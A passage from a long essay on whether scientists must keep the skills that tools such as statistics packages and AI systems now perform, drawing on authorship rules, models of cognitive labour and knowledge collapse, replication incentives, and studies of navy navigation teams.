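The ecologist's name will be on the paper, and it seems wrong to put one's name to work one can't check. The most widely cited rules on authorship are in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). They require an author to have contributed substantially to the work, helped to draft the paper or reviewed it critically, and approved the final version, and to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

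That last criterion requires much less than the every-user view, though its opening sounds similar. Authors are accountable for ensuring that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part of the work are "appropriately investigated and resolved", but ICMJE does not say who has to investigate. An author who receives a worrying letter about the regression and takes it to a competent statistician has done what the criterion requires.

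The next lines support this reading. Authors should be able to say which co-authors are responsible for which other parts, and this would hardly matter if every author could check everything. They should also have confidence in the integrity of their co-authors' contributions. ICMJE asks more of large groups, whose members should have full confidence in both the accuracy and the integrity of each other's work. An author can have such confidence in a colleague because of her record, without being able to follow her calculations.

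So within a paper, ICMJE's criteria come close to the community view. But a tool can't be a co-author, so when a tool does part of the work, a human author presumably has to be responsible for that part. Read this way, the criteria require every paper to have an author who is answerable for each important tool, and ten specialists couldn't fill that role for a field of 1,000.

ICMJE is stricter about AI. It says authors should carefully review and edit what an AI system produces, because the output can sound authoritative and still be wrong. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* adds that authors should always check the accuracy and validity of their content before submission. These duties apply before anyone has raised a question. But ICMJE addresses them to "authors" in general, so one capable author could perhaps carry them out for the rest. The authorship text has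 no matching instruction for statistics packages, although a package can no more take responsibility than a chatbot can.

Rules about data follow a similar pattern. ICMJE (2026) added a section on clinical trials in January, which says that all authors should have the ability to review the data behind the results. Where academic and non-academic institutions collaborate, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. "Ability" probably means permission rather than skill, since the same passage deals with what research agreements should allow. The Texas Heart Institute Journal asks only one or two authors to have full access to the data.

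An author can sign a statement of responsibility for an analysis without being able to check it. JAMA group journals require a declaration that at least one author had full access to the data and takes responsibility for the accuracy of the analysis. *Is “Full Access to All the Data” Necessary? (2026)*, an essay that was not peer reviewed, claims that this declaration is false in up to 100 papers in these journals. The papers used TriNetX, a point-and-click platform on which users select groups of patients and run a limited set of analyses. If the essay is right, many authors have vouched for data they could not fully inspect.

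*When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) proposes a standard between just signing a paper and checking everything in it. An author must be able to understand, justify and defend the claims within her own contribution, without treating a model's output as sufficient justification. She does not have to be able to produce the result from scratch. If a referee asks why the ecologist believes her estimate, she could answer that she knows what it means, that the package recovered the right figure from invented data, and that statisticians have tested the routine. Answering only that the package printed the estimate would not be enough.

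The best reply to the argument from responsibility is that large collaborations already publish papers that no single author can fully answer for. Mirończuk reports that Levy argued this in 2025, partly to challenge the usual reason for excluding AI systems from authorship. Mirończuk accepts the point about whole papers, so he limits his standard to each author's own part. This doesn't help the ecologist much, because the regression is her part of the paper.

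### Can people check work they have never done?

Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, thinks much more than this short defence is necessary. The paper is about AI agents that carry out whole social science studies, and it describes a "verification gap": people who took no part in producing an output cannot reliably verify it. Zhang holds that verifying an output takes the same expertise as producing it. A researcher who has never coded interviews by hand can't tell whether an AI has found the right themes in them.

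If this is true, a user who can't do the task can't check it either, so she has to keep the whole skill or depend entirely on people who have it. That would rule out the middle positions. Zhang offers the claim as part of a conceptual framework and doesn't test it.

The first half of the claim is too strong, because referees find mistakes in studies they took no part in. The second half, about expertise, is more plausible, but it also has clear exceptions. Goldman points out that people who could never repair an air-conditioning system can see that it works once it has been repaired.

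Least squares has a less obvious exception. The ecologist can use a spreadsheet to confirm a solution that she could not have found. For each lake, she subtracts the number of fish that the regression predicts from the number counted, and multiplies the result by the lake's altitude. She then adds up these products for all the lakes. If the estimates minimize the sum of squared gaps between counted and predicted fish, the total is zero, and the same is true for temperature and for pollution. In matrix form, Xᵀ(y − Xβ̂) = 0.

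The check is weak for data like hers, where altitude and temperature carry almost the same information, because quite different sets of estimates all bring the totals close to zero. She would have to know how close is close enough. Arithmetic also cannot show that a straight line was the right thing to fit.

One of Zhang's examples shows what the claim gets right. The variance inflation factor measures how much overlap between variables increases the uncertainty of an estimate. For altitude it is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in altitude that the other variables account for. If R² is 0.99, the factor is 100, and the standard error of the altitude estimate, the usual measure of its uncertainty, is ten times what it would be without the overlap. Zhang says that someone who has never calculated this factor by hand can't assess whether an AI's diagnostics suit the data. The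 ecologist does need to know what the factor measures, and that a high factor for altitude matters less if she cares only about pollution and pollution overlaps with neither of the other two variables. Calculating it once by hand may be a good way to learn this, but it is probably not the only way, and Zhang elsewhere recommends delegating regressions to AI because their outputs are verifiable.

Checking is no easier than doing the work when the possible error is an omission. Confirming that an article cited by an AI exists takes a minute, but finding out whether the AI missed an important one requires searching the literature again. Similarly, a reader can compare a proposed interview theme with the passages quoted to support it, but she can discover a missing theme only by reading the transcripts. Zhang's claim is nearly right for omissions, because a user who can't do the work can check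 what the tool delivers but can say little about what it left out.

### How far "nobody can check everything" reaches

The main reply to the view that every user must still be able to do the work is that no scientist can check every tool she uses. The ecologist's results depend on a satellite positioning receiver, a thermometer, a chemical analyser and a spreadsheet before they reach the statistics package. Uygun Tunç, in *We Should Redefine Scientific Expertise*, argues that scientists typically have an incomplete understanding of the tools and methods they rely on, so expertise should mean the competence that a research question requires, whether it is found in one person, a person with a computer, or a whole team. Levy adds that co-authors typically can't replicate each other's work. If the ecologist spent a week a year keeping up the skill behind each of thirty tools, it would take more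 than half her year.

This objection is decisive against requiring every user to be able to redo the work, but much weaker against requiring them to check a little. Half an hour on each of the thirty tools comes to fifteen hours, so a user can know something about all of them, even if there is a limit to how much she can know about each.

It also suggests that she should spend more time studying the regression than the thermometer. A broken thermometer that gives the same reading at every lake is easy to notice, and many other people use the same model. A wrong regression estimate looks just like a right one, and it may be wrong only for her lakes.

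### A short list for the regression user

What a user should study depends on what she wants to be able to do with specialists. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished two abilities. People with contributory expertise can do a field's work well enough to add to it, while people with interactional expertise can only discuss it competently with those who do it. Collins himself had interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics. He could not have run the experiments, but he had spent decades among the physicists who did, and when some of them compared his written answers to technical questions with a real physicist's, they had trouble telling which were his.

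In his paper, Goldman similarly allowed that someone who knew the evidence and the opinions in a field could count as an expert in a weak sense, even if her own views on its main questions were mostly wrong.

Full interactional expertise takes years of conversation to acquire, so it is too much to require for every tool. It also can't replace the reserve of specialists who can still do the work. Collins and Evans held that people acquire it by spending time with such specialists, so newcomers would have nobody to learn it from once the last of them had gone.

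The ecologist needs only a small part of it. She already has contributory expertise about lakes, which the statistician lacks. To make use of the statistician she has to see when something may be wrong, describe it so that the statistician can act on it, and understand the reply. For regression, a minimal list might look like this:

1. She knows what the estimate means: the expected difference in fish between two lakes that differ by one unit of pollution and have the same temperature and altitude. Before running the package she can write down what size would surprise her.
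2. She knows some changes that should make no difference to the pollution estimate, such as sorting the lakes in another order or switching the units of altitude.
3. She can run the package on invented data with a known answer, built on her own measurements.
4. She knows the common conditions under which the method misleads, such as two variables that carry nearly the same information or a relationship that isn't a straight line, and she can plot her data to look for them.
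5. She records the version of the package, its settings and the exact data, so that someone else can reproduce the problem.
6. She knows who could diagnose a fault and where they publish warnings, and she holds back a result that has failed a check until one of them has looked at it.

The first four items help the user notice a fault, and the last two help her reach the people who can diagnose it and redo the work. None requires her to know how the package inverts a matrix. Mirończuk poses broadly similar questions to authors who delegate analysis to AI. He suggests tests, code review and comparison with reference data, and asks whether the author can explain the procedure. He says nobody has yet tested whether such practices work.

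The S-Plus fault gives some idea of what the list could catch. The fourth item would not have helped a user who had never heard of the stopping rule. The third could have, since Dominici and colleagues measured the bias in much the same way, using simulated deaths for which they had set the true effect. But they ran 1,000 simulated series, and a user who tried five might have attributed the overestimate to chance.

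## Models of whether anyone keeps a skill that a tool has made optional

The last item on the ecologist's list, knowing who could diagnose a fault, helps only if someone can. Heidari and Mohseni want scientific communities to keep such people, but in most fields nobody decides how many there will be. Each scientist chooses what to learn, largely with her own career in mind. Philosophers and economists have modeled the combined effect of these choices, and their models differ on whether a reserve of such people will form without a plan.

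### Ambition in place of a plan

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it, or guess and build models out of toy parts. Any single chemist has a better chance with the X-rays, so they all use them. They never find the structure, because only model-building could have revealed it.

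In a neighbouring country, the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of the prize. A chemist's own chance is therefore p(n)/n, where n is the number of people using the method and p(n) is the probability that it succeeds with that many. She leaves the first method for the second if

p₂(m + 1)/(m + 1) > p₁(n)/n

where m is the number of people already using the second. A crowded method is like a lottery that has sold too many tickets, and people leave it until nobody can gain by switching. If both methods respond quickly to extra workers, about p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) of the N chemists end up on the better one, where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of success with unlimited numbers of people. Kitcher concluded that a thirst for fame can sometimes divide a community's work better than high-mindedness does.

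The same reasoning applies to a skill that a tool has made optional. In an example with illustrative figures, 100 scientists have a problem to solve. The tool route succeeds with probability 0.9, however many people use it. If m people work by hand, they succeed with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−m/5)), which rises quickly at first and never passes 0.3. Both routes can succeed in this example, a possibility Kitcher excluded for simplicity, so each route has its own prize.

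| People already working by hand | Expected share of a prize for the next person to join them | Expected share for someone who stays with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.010 |
| 24 | 0.0119 | 0.0118 |
| 25 | 0.0115 | 0.0120 |

The first person to work by hand expects six times as much as she would with the tool. Others follow until 25 people work by hand, and then no one else switches. Nobody planned this reserve, and it is larger than the community needs. With 25 people, the chance of solving the problem by hand is 30%, but it would have been 26% with only ten.

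Kitcher also described a case in which the mechanism fails because a method achieves almost nothing until enough people use it. Suppose hand work reaches its full 0.3 chance only with 20 people, and the first few achieve less than a proportional share of that. Under Kitcher's formula for such methods, the first person to switch to hand work would expect 0.002 of a prize, so she would stay with the tool, and so would everyone else. Five people who switched together would expect 0.0094 each, slightly more than the 0.009 they gave up, and others would then gain by joining them. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who can switch a whole group at once. A skill that depends on shared reference data, or on having colleagues to learn it from, may well be like this.

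### When hand work pays only if the tool fails

The example is generous to people who work by hand, because it gives them a prize even when the tool has already solved the problem. A scientist who spends a month confirming a tool's answer by hand shouldn't expect much credit. Suppose instead that hand work earns a prize only when the tool's answer is wrong, which happens 1 time in 100. (The tool route's other failures have causes such as poor data.) The first person to work by hand then expects about 0.0005 of a prize, against 0.009 with the tool, so nobody switches and the skill disappears.

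A bigger prize for catching an error could bring the skill back, but it would have to be about 17 times the ordinary prize to attract the first person and about 38 times to keep ten. If the tool improved until it was wrong only 1 time in 1,000, attracting the first person would take a prize 166 times the ordinary one. As the tool becomes more reliable, a community can rely less on ambition to keep anyone able to check it.

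Economics journals seem to reward checking mainly when it overturns a result. Galiani, Gertler and Romero, in *Incentives for Replication in Economics*, surveyed editors and found that almost all would in principle publish a replication that overturned the original result, but only 29% would consider one that confirmed it. The philosopher Felipe Romero (not the economist), in *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017), traces the problem to the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it. Kitcher, and later Michael Strevens, had explained how competition for credit usefully spreads scientists over different methods. Romero replies that their case assumes published findings can be replicated, and that the same competition discourages scientists from checking whether they can be.

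Kitcher's model is also hard to apply to tools because he assumed that everyone can recognise whether an answer is correct. When a statistics package prints a plausible but wrong estimate, nobody knows it is wrong until somebody checks, and until then there is no prize for catching the error. A young scientist deciding whether to learn the old method would see hardly any recorded failures and reasonably learn something else.

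Not everyone works for prizes. Kitcher allowed that perseverance and loyalty might also keep people on an unpopular method, and Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that a good division of labour depends on institutions as well as on an invisible hand. A few people will always program their own regressions because they enjoy it, but the model can't predict how many.

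### Learners and copiers

A model from the study of cultural evolution has a more hopeful result for whether the skill survives, but a less hopeful one for how well people do. Suppose that working something out for yourself always gives the right answer, worth 1, but takes effort that subtracts 0.4, and that copying somebody else takes no effort. When copiers are rare, they nearly always copy a learner and get close to 1, so copying spreads. As it spreads, more people copy from other copiers, whose answers may be out of date. Copying stops spreading when it gives the right answer only 60% of the time, because learners and copiers then do equally well. Some learners always remain, but everyone averages 0.6, the same as before anyone copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

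*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports that Collins and colleagues simulated the paradox in a population that could also learn from an AI system, which tracked the population's average. The paradox persisted unless people whose copying had failed could relearn the task for themselves. In a related model, from *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), people can do a task themselves, use AI or do nothing. Using AI can be the sensible choice for each person and still leave everyone worse off, because AI systems get worse as they train on their own output.

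Ordinary members of the population can relearn after a failed copy only if they have two parts of fallback competence, noticing the failure and redoing the work. They also give up copying only if wrong answers hurt them. A hunter who copies an outdated route notices when he comes home hungry, but a scientist who publishes a wrong estimate may not notice and may even be promoted. Where errors go unnoticed, the number of learners could fall well below the level the paradox predicts.

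### Knowledge as a by-product

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, models how people often add to shared knowledge without meaning to, and how AI can reduce that contribution. A scientist who struggles with her own data learns about the data and also learns something about the method that could help everyone. If an AI system tells her what she wants to know about her data, she has less reason to struggle, and the field loses what she would have learned about the method.

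Each person makes two judgements. One is general, such as how regressions mislead when variables overlap, and the other is about her own case, such as what is happening in her lakes. Getting the case right is worth nothing unless the general judgement is right too. Shared knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

X' = 1/(Σ² + 1/(X + λE))

- X is the precision of the community's general knowledge, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error.
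- E is the total effort that people put in during the period, and λ is the precision that each unit of effort adds to shared knowledge.
- Σ² measures how far the truth moves between periods, for instance because instruments and methods change.
- X' is the precision that the next generation inherits.

If precision X starts at 0.5, the error has a variance of 2. Effort that adds λE = 0.5 raises precision to 1 and lowers the variance to 1. The truth then moves, which adds Σ² = 1 to the variance, so the next generation also starts at X = 0.5. A general judgement counts as correct if its error is less than one unit, which happens with probability 2Φ(√X) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If everybody stopped work, the variance would grow by 1 every period, and this probability would fall from 52% to 23% in ten periods.

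Accurate AI advice lowers E because extra precision helps less when someone already has plenty. The same formula gives a person's chance of being right about her own case. That chance rises from 68% to 84% when her precision there goes from 1 to 2, but only from 95% to 97% when it goes from 4 to 5. If an AI system has already taken her to 4, she has little reason to spend another evening working on it. Because she works less, X is lower for the next generation. Its members then have even less reason to work, since a correct judgement about one's own case is more often wasted when X is low.

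Whether the decline ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. In the model, an effort of e has a disutility of e^α/α. When effort is small, it is proportional to the reward raised to the power 1/(α − 1). Halving the reward therefore halves the effort if α is 2, but cuts it to about a thirtieth if α is 1.2.

If X is already tiny and falls to a hundredth of its value, the reward for effort, which scales with √X, falls to a tenth. The effort needed to keep X steady scales with X², so it falls to a ten-thousandth. With α = 2, people supply a tenth of their former effort, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. With α = 1.2, they supply a hundred-thousandth, which is too little, and X keeps falling. The threshold is α = 1.25. When α is below this, a community whose knowledge gets close enough to zero ends up at zero, and if AI advice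 is accurate enough, every community does. When α is above it, any community with some knowledge settles at a positive level, but more accurate AI lowers that level, which approaches zero as accuracy grows without limit.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator deliberately add noise to AI advice. If general knowledge is already too low, the regulator first suppresses the advice so that people rebuild that knowledge, then permanently caps the advice's accuracy at the level that gives the highest long-run welfare. They also show that better pooling of what people learn always helps. In science, adding noise would mean deliberately putting errors into research, which few scientists would accept. Letting early-career researchers work without AI until they are competent, as Heidari and Mohseni suggest, would preserve some of the learning effort with less harm to research.

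Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that no developer has a reason to make its own product worse, and that the whole result depends on the elasticity of effort, or how strongly people cut back as AI improves, which nobody has measured. They expect it to vary a great deal. Licences, liability and reputation keep doctors and engineers from abandoning their training when a machine answers well, but the model gives everyone the same elasticity.

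Acemoglu and colleagues show that the figure of 1/4 changes to β/4 if a person's contribution to shared knowledge grows as e^β rather than in proportion to e, so 1/4 is not a figure to look for in a survey, either.

Nobody has observed the whole loop, in which less effort leads to poorer shared knowledge and then to poorer AI advice, though there is some evidence for one part of it. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study which found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help each other, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. But programmers may have moved their discussions to private channels, and people who save time by using AI may spend it on other work that adds to public knowledge.

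### A few people whose work is keeping knowledge

The collapse model has no specialists. Everyone is alike and works on her own case for her own benefit, so everyone stops together. Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that human populations aren't like that. In every population that anthropologists have studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age, and they remain productive. One theory is that people live so long because these women help their descendants survive. Robbins argues that fields of knowledge have similar people, such as senior practitioners whose main work is to maintain what others know. AI advice doesn't reduce their effort, because they weren't working to get an answer for themselves.

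If such people add a constant amount c to shared knowledge X in every period, X can no longer settle at zero, because c raises it again. Robbins notes that Acemoglu and colleagues had already proved this for a constant input from AI-generated data. They also mentioned that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, keep effort from falling too far. But they treated these standards as part of everybody's costs, whereas Robbins wants a separate group of people to supply c.

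The formula also shows how much such a group achieves. Suppose that everyone else's effort falls to zero and Σ² = 1. Shared knowledge then settles where X = 1/(1 + 1/(X + c)), which gives

X = (−c + √(c² + 4c))/2

| Constant input c | Shared knowledge X | Chance of a correct general judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 57% |
| Without limit | 1 | 68% |

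Robbins is right that a small group prevents collapse, but its size determines how much knowledge survives. Suppose each of the 1,000 scientists in the imagined field used to contribute 0.001, for a total of 1. If ten of them continue at the old rate and the other 990 stop, the chance of a correct general judgement falls from 57% to 24%. If the ten make contributing their main work and each contributes ten times as much, the chance falls only to 40%.

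These figures are lower bounds, because the others would not stop altogether. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when a constant input maintains some general knowledge, ordinary people have a reason to put in some effort too.

The first specialists matter most. Going from nobody to an input of 0.01 adds 24 percentage points, while going from 57% to 65% would take six times the field's original effort. This favours the community view, as long as that view isn't taken to mean that any reserve is enough.

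How fast a task changes also matters. If the truth moved with a variance of 0.01 per period, ten people working at the old rate would keep the chance at 68%, compared with nearly 100% with all 1,000. A handful of people might be enough for matrix inversion, which has changed little in decades, but they would struggle to keep up with methods that are replaced every year.

One important assumption makes the model too favorable to a small reserve. X is public, so whatever the specialists know reaches every user at once and free of charge. In a real field, somebody has to publish a warning and somebody has to read it. X also doesn't distinguish a field in which many people could notice an error from one in which two people could repair the software. Because c is a smooth, constant flow, the model has no years in which three of the ten specialists retire and a fourth falls ill. The skill also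 doesn't deteriorate when newcomers learn it imperfectly, whereas it does in Joseph Henrich's model of skill loss in small populations.

### Where the next specialists come from

Robbins's senior practitioners were once juniors, and they probably learned their judgement by doing the work that tools now do. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 model by the economist Enrique Ide, in which firms that automate entry-level tasks may harm long-run growth, because novices pick up tacit knowledge by working with experts. Robbins considers Ide's model the closest match to grandmothers among the works they cite, but treats the flow of experienced people as a fact about human populations. There will always be old scientists, but they may not have thirty years of practice at tasks such as inverting matrices.

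The harm would take a long time to show. Suppose a field has ten specialists, each works for thirty years, and one retires every three years. If newcomers stop learning the skill today, the field still has five specialists after fifteen years, and most users will have noticed nothing. If it then starts training replacements, and training takes ten years, only two of the original ten will be left when the first replacement is ready. Those two will also have done most of the teaching, on top of their other work.

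This can happen even if a field hires as many newcomers as before, if it has them supervise the tool away from the people who could show them how the calculation works. Ide's model concerns firms, and a university has other ways to pass on a skill, including courses. Courses can teach the algebra of least squares, but they are less likely to teach students to sense when a curve is too smooth. Noticing may therefore be the first of the four parts of fallback competence to suffer when the beginner's work disappears, even though it requires the least mathematics.

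### Paying people to check

If scientists' own ambition doesn't maintain a reserve of skilled people, a community can pay for one. In *Who Should Do Replication Labor?*, Felipe Romero considers how to do this for replication, the repetition of other people's studies. He sets three conditions. The people who do it should have nothing to gain from either result. They should repeat a study several times, since a single failed attempt tends to start a dispute over who made the mistake. And they must be able to make a career of it.

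Romero judges five schemes by these conditions, and some of the schemes resemble positions in the debate about tools. Checking is every user's job if researchers must repeat their own experiments before publishing, or if anyone who wants to build on a finding must repeat it first. Romero objects that both groups want the finding to hold. The psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments in support of precognition, the ability to sense future events, and most of his colleagues still didn't believe the results. Romero also cites a review of replications in psychology. Teams that included at least one of the original researchers had carried out 52.9% of the replications, and these were more likely to succeed than replications by others.

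Students could replicate studies as part of their training, which would also teach them the methods. But the original researchers could easily blame a student's failed replication on inexperience. Results carry more weight when groups of laboratories repeat a study together. One such project had 36 laboratories, and the 51 authors of its report had to share the credit. Romero expects enthusiasm for such projects to fade once they are no longer new.

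He proposes dividing scientists into discovery researchers, who look for new findings, and confirmation researchers, who mainly replicate studies, reanalyse data and combine results. Confirmation researchers would have their own career track at universities, and their promotion would not depend on positive results. *The Division of Replication Labor* (2022) argues for a similar reform, on the grounds that nobody in the affected fields is now explicitly responsible for confirmation work or rewarded for it. In the example with 100 scientists, a confirmation researcher would get a salary whether or not the tool fails, instead of her 0.0005 share of a prize.

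Romero wrote mainly about laboratory experiments in social and cognitive psychology, and he supports the scheme with arguments, not a trial. Confirmation researchers might still get less respect than discoverers, and able people would then avoid the job. Galiani and colleagues would have journals organise the replication themselves, after they accept a paper and before they publish it. This would spread the checking more evenly than now, when most of it goes to papers that economists consider important. Journals would also have to work with the data and software that authors post, which Galiani and colleagues found very hard to use.

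How professionals replicate studies also affects how well they serve as a reserve behind a tool. A confirmation researcher in 2001 could have taken a study of particles and daily deaths, collected fresh data from another city, and run the same S-Plus function with the same default settings. She would have produced a second estimate that was too high, which would have seemed to confirm the first. To find the fault, she would have needed time to repeat the analysis with stricter settings or a different kind of regression, and enough knowledge of the method to see why that was worth doing.

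## How working teams share out knowledge

Kitcher's chemists each decide which method to use, and the people in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues each decide how hard to work. But members of real teams overhear and correct each other and take over each other's jobs, so a skill can survive among them without anyone choosing to keep it. One of the most detailed records of this comes from a warship.

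### Finding a ship's position

In 1984, Hutchins studied how the crew of a US Navy ship navigated. He had planned to study how individuals think, but in *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) he treats the whole team, with its charts and instruments, as one system that computes. This approach is called distributed cognition.

The *Review Symposium* on the book (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) describes the routine. In narrow waters, a team of up to ten people fixes the ship's position about every three minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks between them. They read each landmark's direction from a scale linked to the gyrocompass, which finds true north with a spinning wheel. They report the numbers over an intercom to a recorder, who writes them down and reads them aloud to the plotter. The plotter draws a line on the chart for each landmark, and the ship is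 where the lines cross. Nobody on the team knows everything that is happening at any one moment.

The team also offloads some of its arithmetic. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a chapter from 1990, describes a shortcut for finding a ship's speed in knots, which is to divide the yards it covers in three minutes by 100. A ship that has gone 1,200 yards is making about 12 knots. The rule works because a nautical mile is roughly 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, but a navigator can use it without knowing that. If the team switched to two-minute intervals and somebody kept dividing by 100, he would report 8 knots instead of 12.

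### The loss of the gyrocompass

The ship was entering San Diego harbour when its engineering plant broke down and it lost its engines and gyrocompass. A large ship can't stop quickly, so it coasted up the channel while the crew looked for a place to anchor.

The sailors could still sight their landmarks, but now they could read only the angle between each landmark and the ship's bow, which navigators call the relative bearing. The plotter needed the angle from true north. A magnetic compass still showed roughly where the bow was pointing, so the team could work out each line from the sum

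true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

Deviation is the compass error that the ship's iron causes, and it changes with the heading. Variation is the local angle between magnetic north and true north. If the compass shows 20°, the deviation is 2°, the variation is 14° and the landmark lies at 290° from the bow, the true bearing is their sum, 326°.

Each landmark takes three additions, so a fix from three landmarks takes nine. Someone with time to think would see that the last three terms are the same for every landmark as long as the ship holds its heading. The team can add those terms once and then add each relative bearing to the total, which takes only five additions.

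*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes how a ship's bridge crew, with no time to think, searched rather chaotically through different ways of doing a calculation and dividing it among themselves. The plotter and the recorder settled into a stable way of sharing the work after about thirty bearings, enough for ten position fixes, and the ship anchored safely.

Hutchins thought the arrangement was what one would hope for from a designer, though no one had designed it. Some of the steps were deliberate, but the division of labour mostly emerged from small adjustments as each man dealt with whatever seemed to be the task in front of him. The participants may have understood the solution afterwards, but he thought it had emerged in the organisation before any of them had worked it out.

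This favors the community view, because if a team can rebuild a procedure from pieces, a reserve needn't include anyone who has the whole procedure ready. But somebody on that bridge had to know that deviation exists and where to look it up, and the team couldn't have learned that through small adjustments. The rebuilding also took time. Ten muddled fixes are dangerous on a drifting ship, while ten muddled analyses could set a research group back by little more than a month.

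The larger difference from research is that the crew knew their compass had failed. The ecologist's package keeps running when its rounding errors grow, so her colleagues would have no reason to start improvising.

### Why neighbours catch each other's errors

Silent errors are common on a ship's bridge too. For *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins watched navigation teams on several ships and recorded some of them at work. The teams made a surprising number of mistakes. Team members corrected virtually all of them, so anyone who saw only the finished positions would not have suspected how many there had been.

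Seifert and Hutchins attribute much of this to the order in which sailors learn the jobs. A novice starts with the simplest work, gathering readings, and later moves on to processing them, so sailors move through the jobs in the same order as the data. A plotter who receives a bad number used to take such readings himself and knows how they go wrong. They say that this overlap in knowledge is not a necessary feature of such systems and was apparently not intentional.

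Having done the junior job is especially useful for diagnosing a mistake. In an example from Seifert and Hutchins, a ship lay directly west of a harbour entrance at noon, and someone asked a novice how much farther west it could go and still be back by 1600. He marked off four hours' travel from the harbour entrance. A more experienced quartermaster saw at once that the ship couldn't go that far. Suppose the ship makes 10 knots and is already 20 miles out. The novice's mark is 40 miles out, and a ship that went there would get home at 1800. The ship needs two of its four hours to get home from its present position, and it can spend half of the remaining two going west, so it has to turn back at 30 miles. The novice had solved a more familiar problem, how far a ship goes in a given time. A colleague who sees that can explain the mistake, but one who sees only that the answer is wrong can do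 little more than complain, which Seifert and Hutchins report also happened.

Overlapping knowledge lets people catch each other's mistakes only if they can see or overhear them and are paying attention. Under a heavy workload, people make more mistakes and have less attention to spare for noticing other people's. Some ships therefore have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who monitors the calculation without doing any of it. This leaves one fewer person to do the work, and the evaluator may catch an error later than someone doing the work would have.

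It also helps if teammates who handle the same number think about it differently. To the sailor at the sight, a bearing may be just three digits on a scale, and he passes on readings that he would recognise as absurd if he thought of them as directions. The plotter has to think of them as directions. He can also check the bearings against each other, because he plots three lines when two would be enough to give a position. In practice the three lines form a small triangle, and a bad bearing makes it bigger.

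Seifert and Hutchins suggest showing the sailors at the sights a full circle of directions, to remind them what the digits mean. But they warn that a sailor who knows what reading to expect may be more likely to see it. Conversation can cause the same problem. In Hutchins's computer simulations of groups, more communication was not always better. People who compare notes too early can settle on a shared interpretation before any of them has looked properly at the evidence, and then they all miss the same error for the same reason.

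### When a tool takes the junior job

Suppose a satellite receiver and an electronic chart replace the sailors who take bearings. Most of the misread digits disappear, which is a gain, but new sailors can no longer join the team by doing that job.

When a tool takes over junior work, a team loses the skill slowly, from the lowest rank up. Suppose a team has five ranks, people spend three years in each, and a tool takes over the lowest rank's work today. After six years, nobody in the second rank will ever have done that work, but everybody in the top rank will have done it until the twelfth year. The last person who has done it will retire after about fifteen years. The senior people, who probably decided to adopt the tool, are therefore the last to lose the skill it replaces. If they judge the team's readiness by their own, they will think the team is safer than it is.

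Research groups similarly divide work by seniority. A doctoral student cleans the data, a postdoctoral researcher fits the models, and a professor who once did both looks at the graphs. If an AI system cleans the data, the professor can still recognise the signs of a badly merged spreadsheet. Her successor in twenty years, who may never have cleaned data, might not. This is the worry behind Ide's model of firms that automate entry-level work, applied here to catching errors.

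A tool that makes fewer mistakes also gives a team fewer chances to learn from them. Seifert and Hutchins found that on the ships, a correction could teach the person who made the mistake, the person who caught it and anyone within earshot. Correcting the tool's remaining mistakes teaches the team little about the mistakes people make.

For *Batten the Hatches*, Von Brock, Raymaker and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who work on US Navy and Coast Guard vessels. Several felt that reliance on electronic navigation had harmed the traditional skills meant to back it up, but this is opinion rather than measurement. The researchers found half of the interviewees through their own professional contacts, and 15 of the 20 belonged to the Coast Guard.

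The interviewees also discussed three imagined emergencies, including false satellite positions in clear weather and the loss of all electronic navigation in a crowded channel at night. They tended to make the ship safe first, using practised seamanship. Von Brock and colleagues think this makes crews resilient but can delay them in discovering that an attack caused the trouble. In the terms used for the ecologist's regression, these mariners are readier to redo the work than to diagnose the fault. Their habits are also better suited to equipment that stops working than to equipment that keeps working but gives false information, as a faulty statistical routine does.

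A group can deliberately keep the overlap in knowledge by having every newcomer do the junior job by hand for a while. This would take extra effort that wasn't needed on the old ships, where somebody had to take the bearings anyway.

### Research groups with no shared ladder

Many scientists depend on colleagues whose jobs they have never done. Wagenknecht calls this dependence opaque when a scientist lacks the expertise to check the colleague's work, and translucent when the scientist has it. She based the distinction partly on observing and interviewing members of two research groups, which she compares in *A Social Epistemology of Research Groups* (2016). One was a planetary science group that drew on several disciplines. The other was a molecular biology laboratory whose members had much more similar training.

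The laboratory is more like the ship, because a senior biologist can often remember doing the kind of experiment that a junior one is reporting. A physicist in the planetary science group who receives a chemist's measurements has no such memory, so one might expect him simply to trust the chemist.

In *Facing the Incompleteness of Epistemic Trust* (2015), Wagenknecht argues that collaborating scientists do not trust each other completely, and that they find indirect ways to assess what they can't assess directly. They discuss the work, ask a colleague to explain a result, and pay attention to how well he responds, since someone who understands his own measurements can usually say why a number came out high. They also rely on trust in institutions, and on an order of authorship that makes some people responsible for more of the paper than others.

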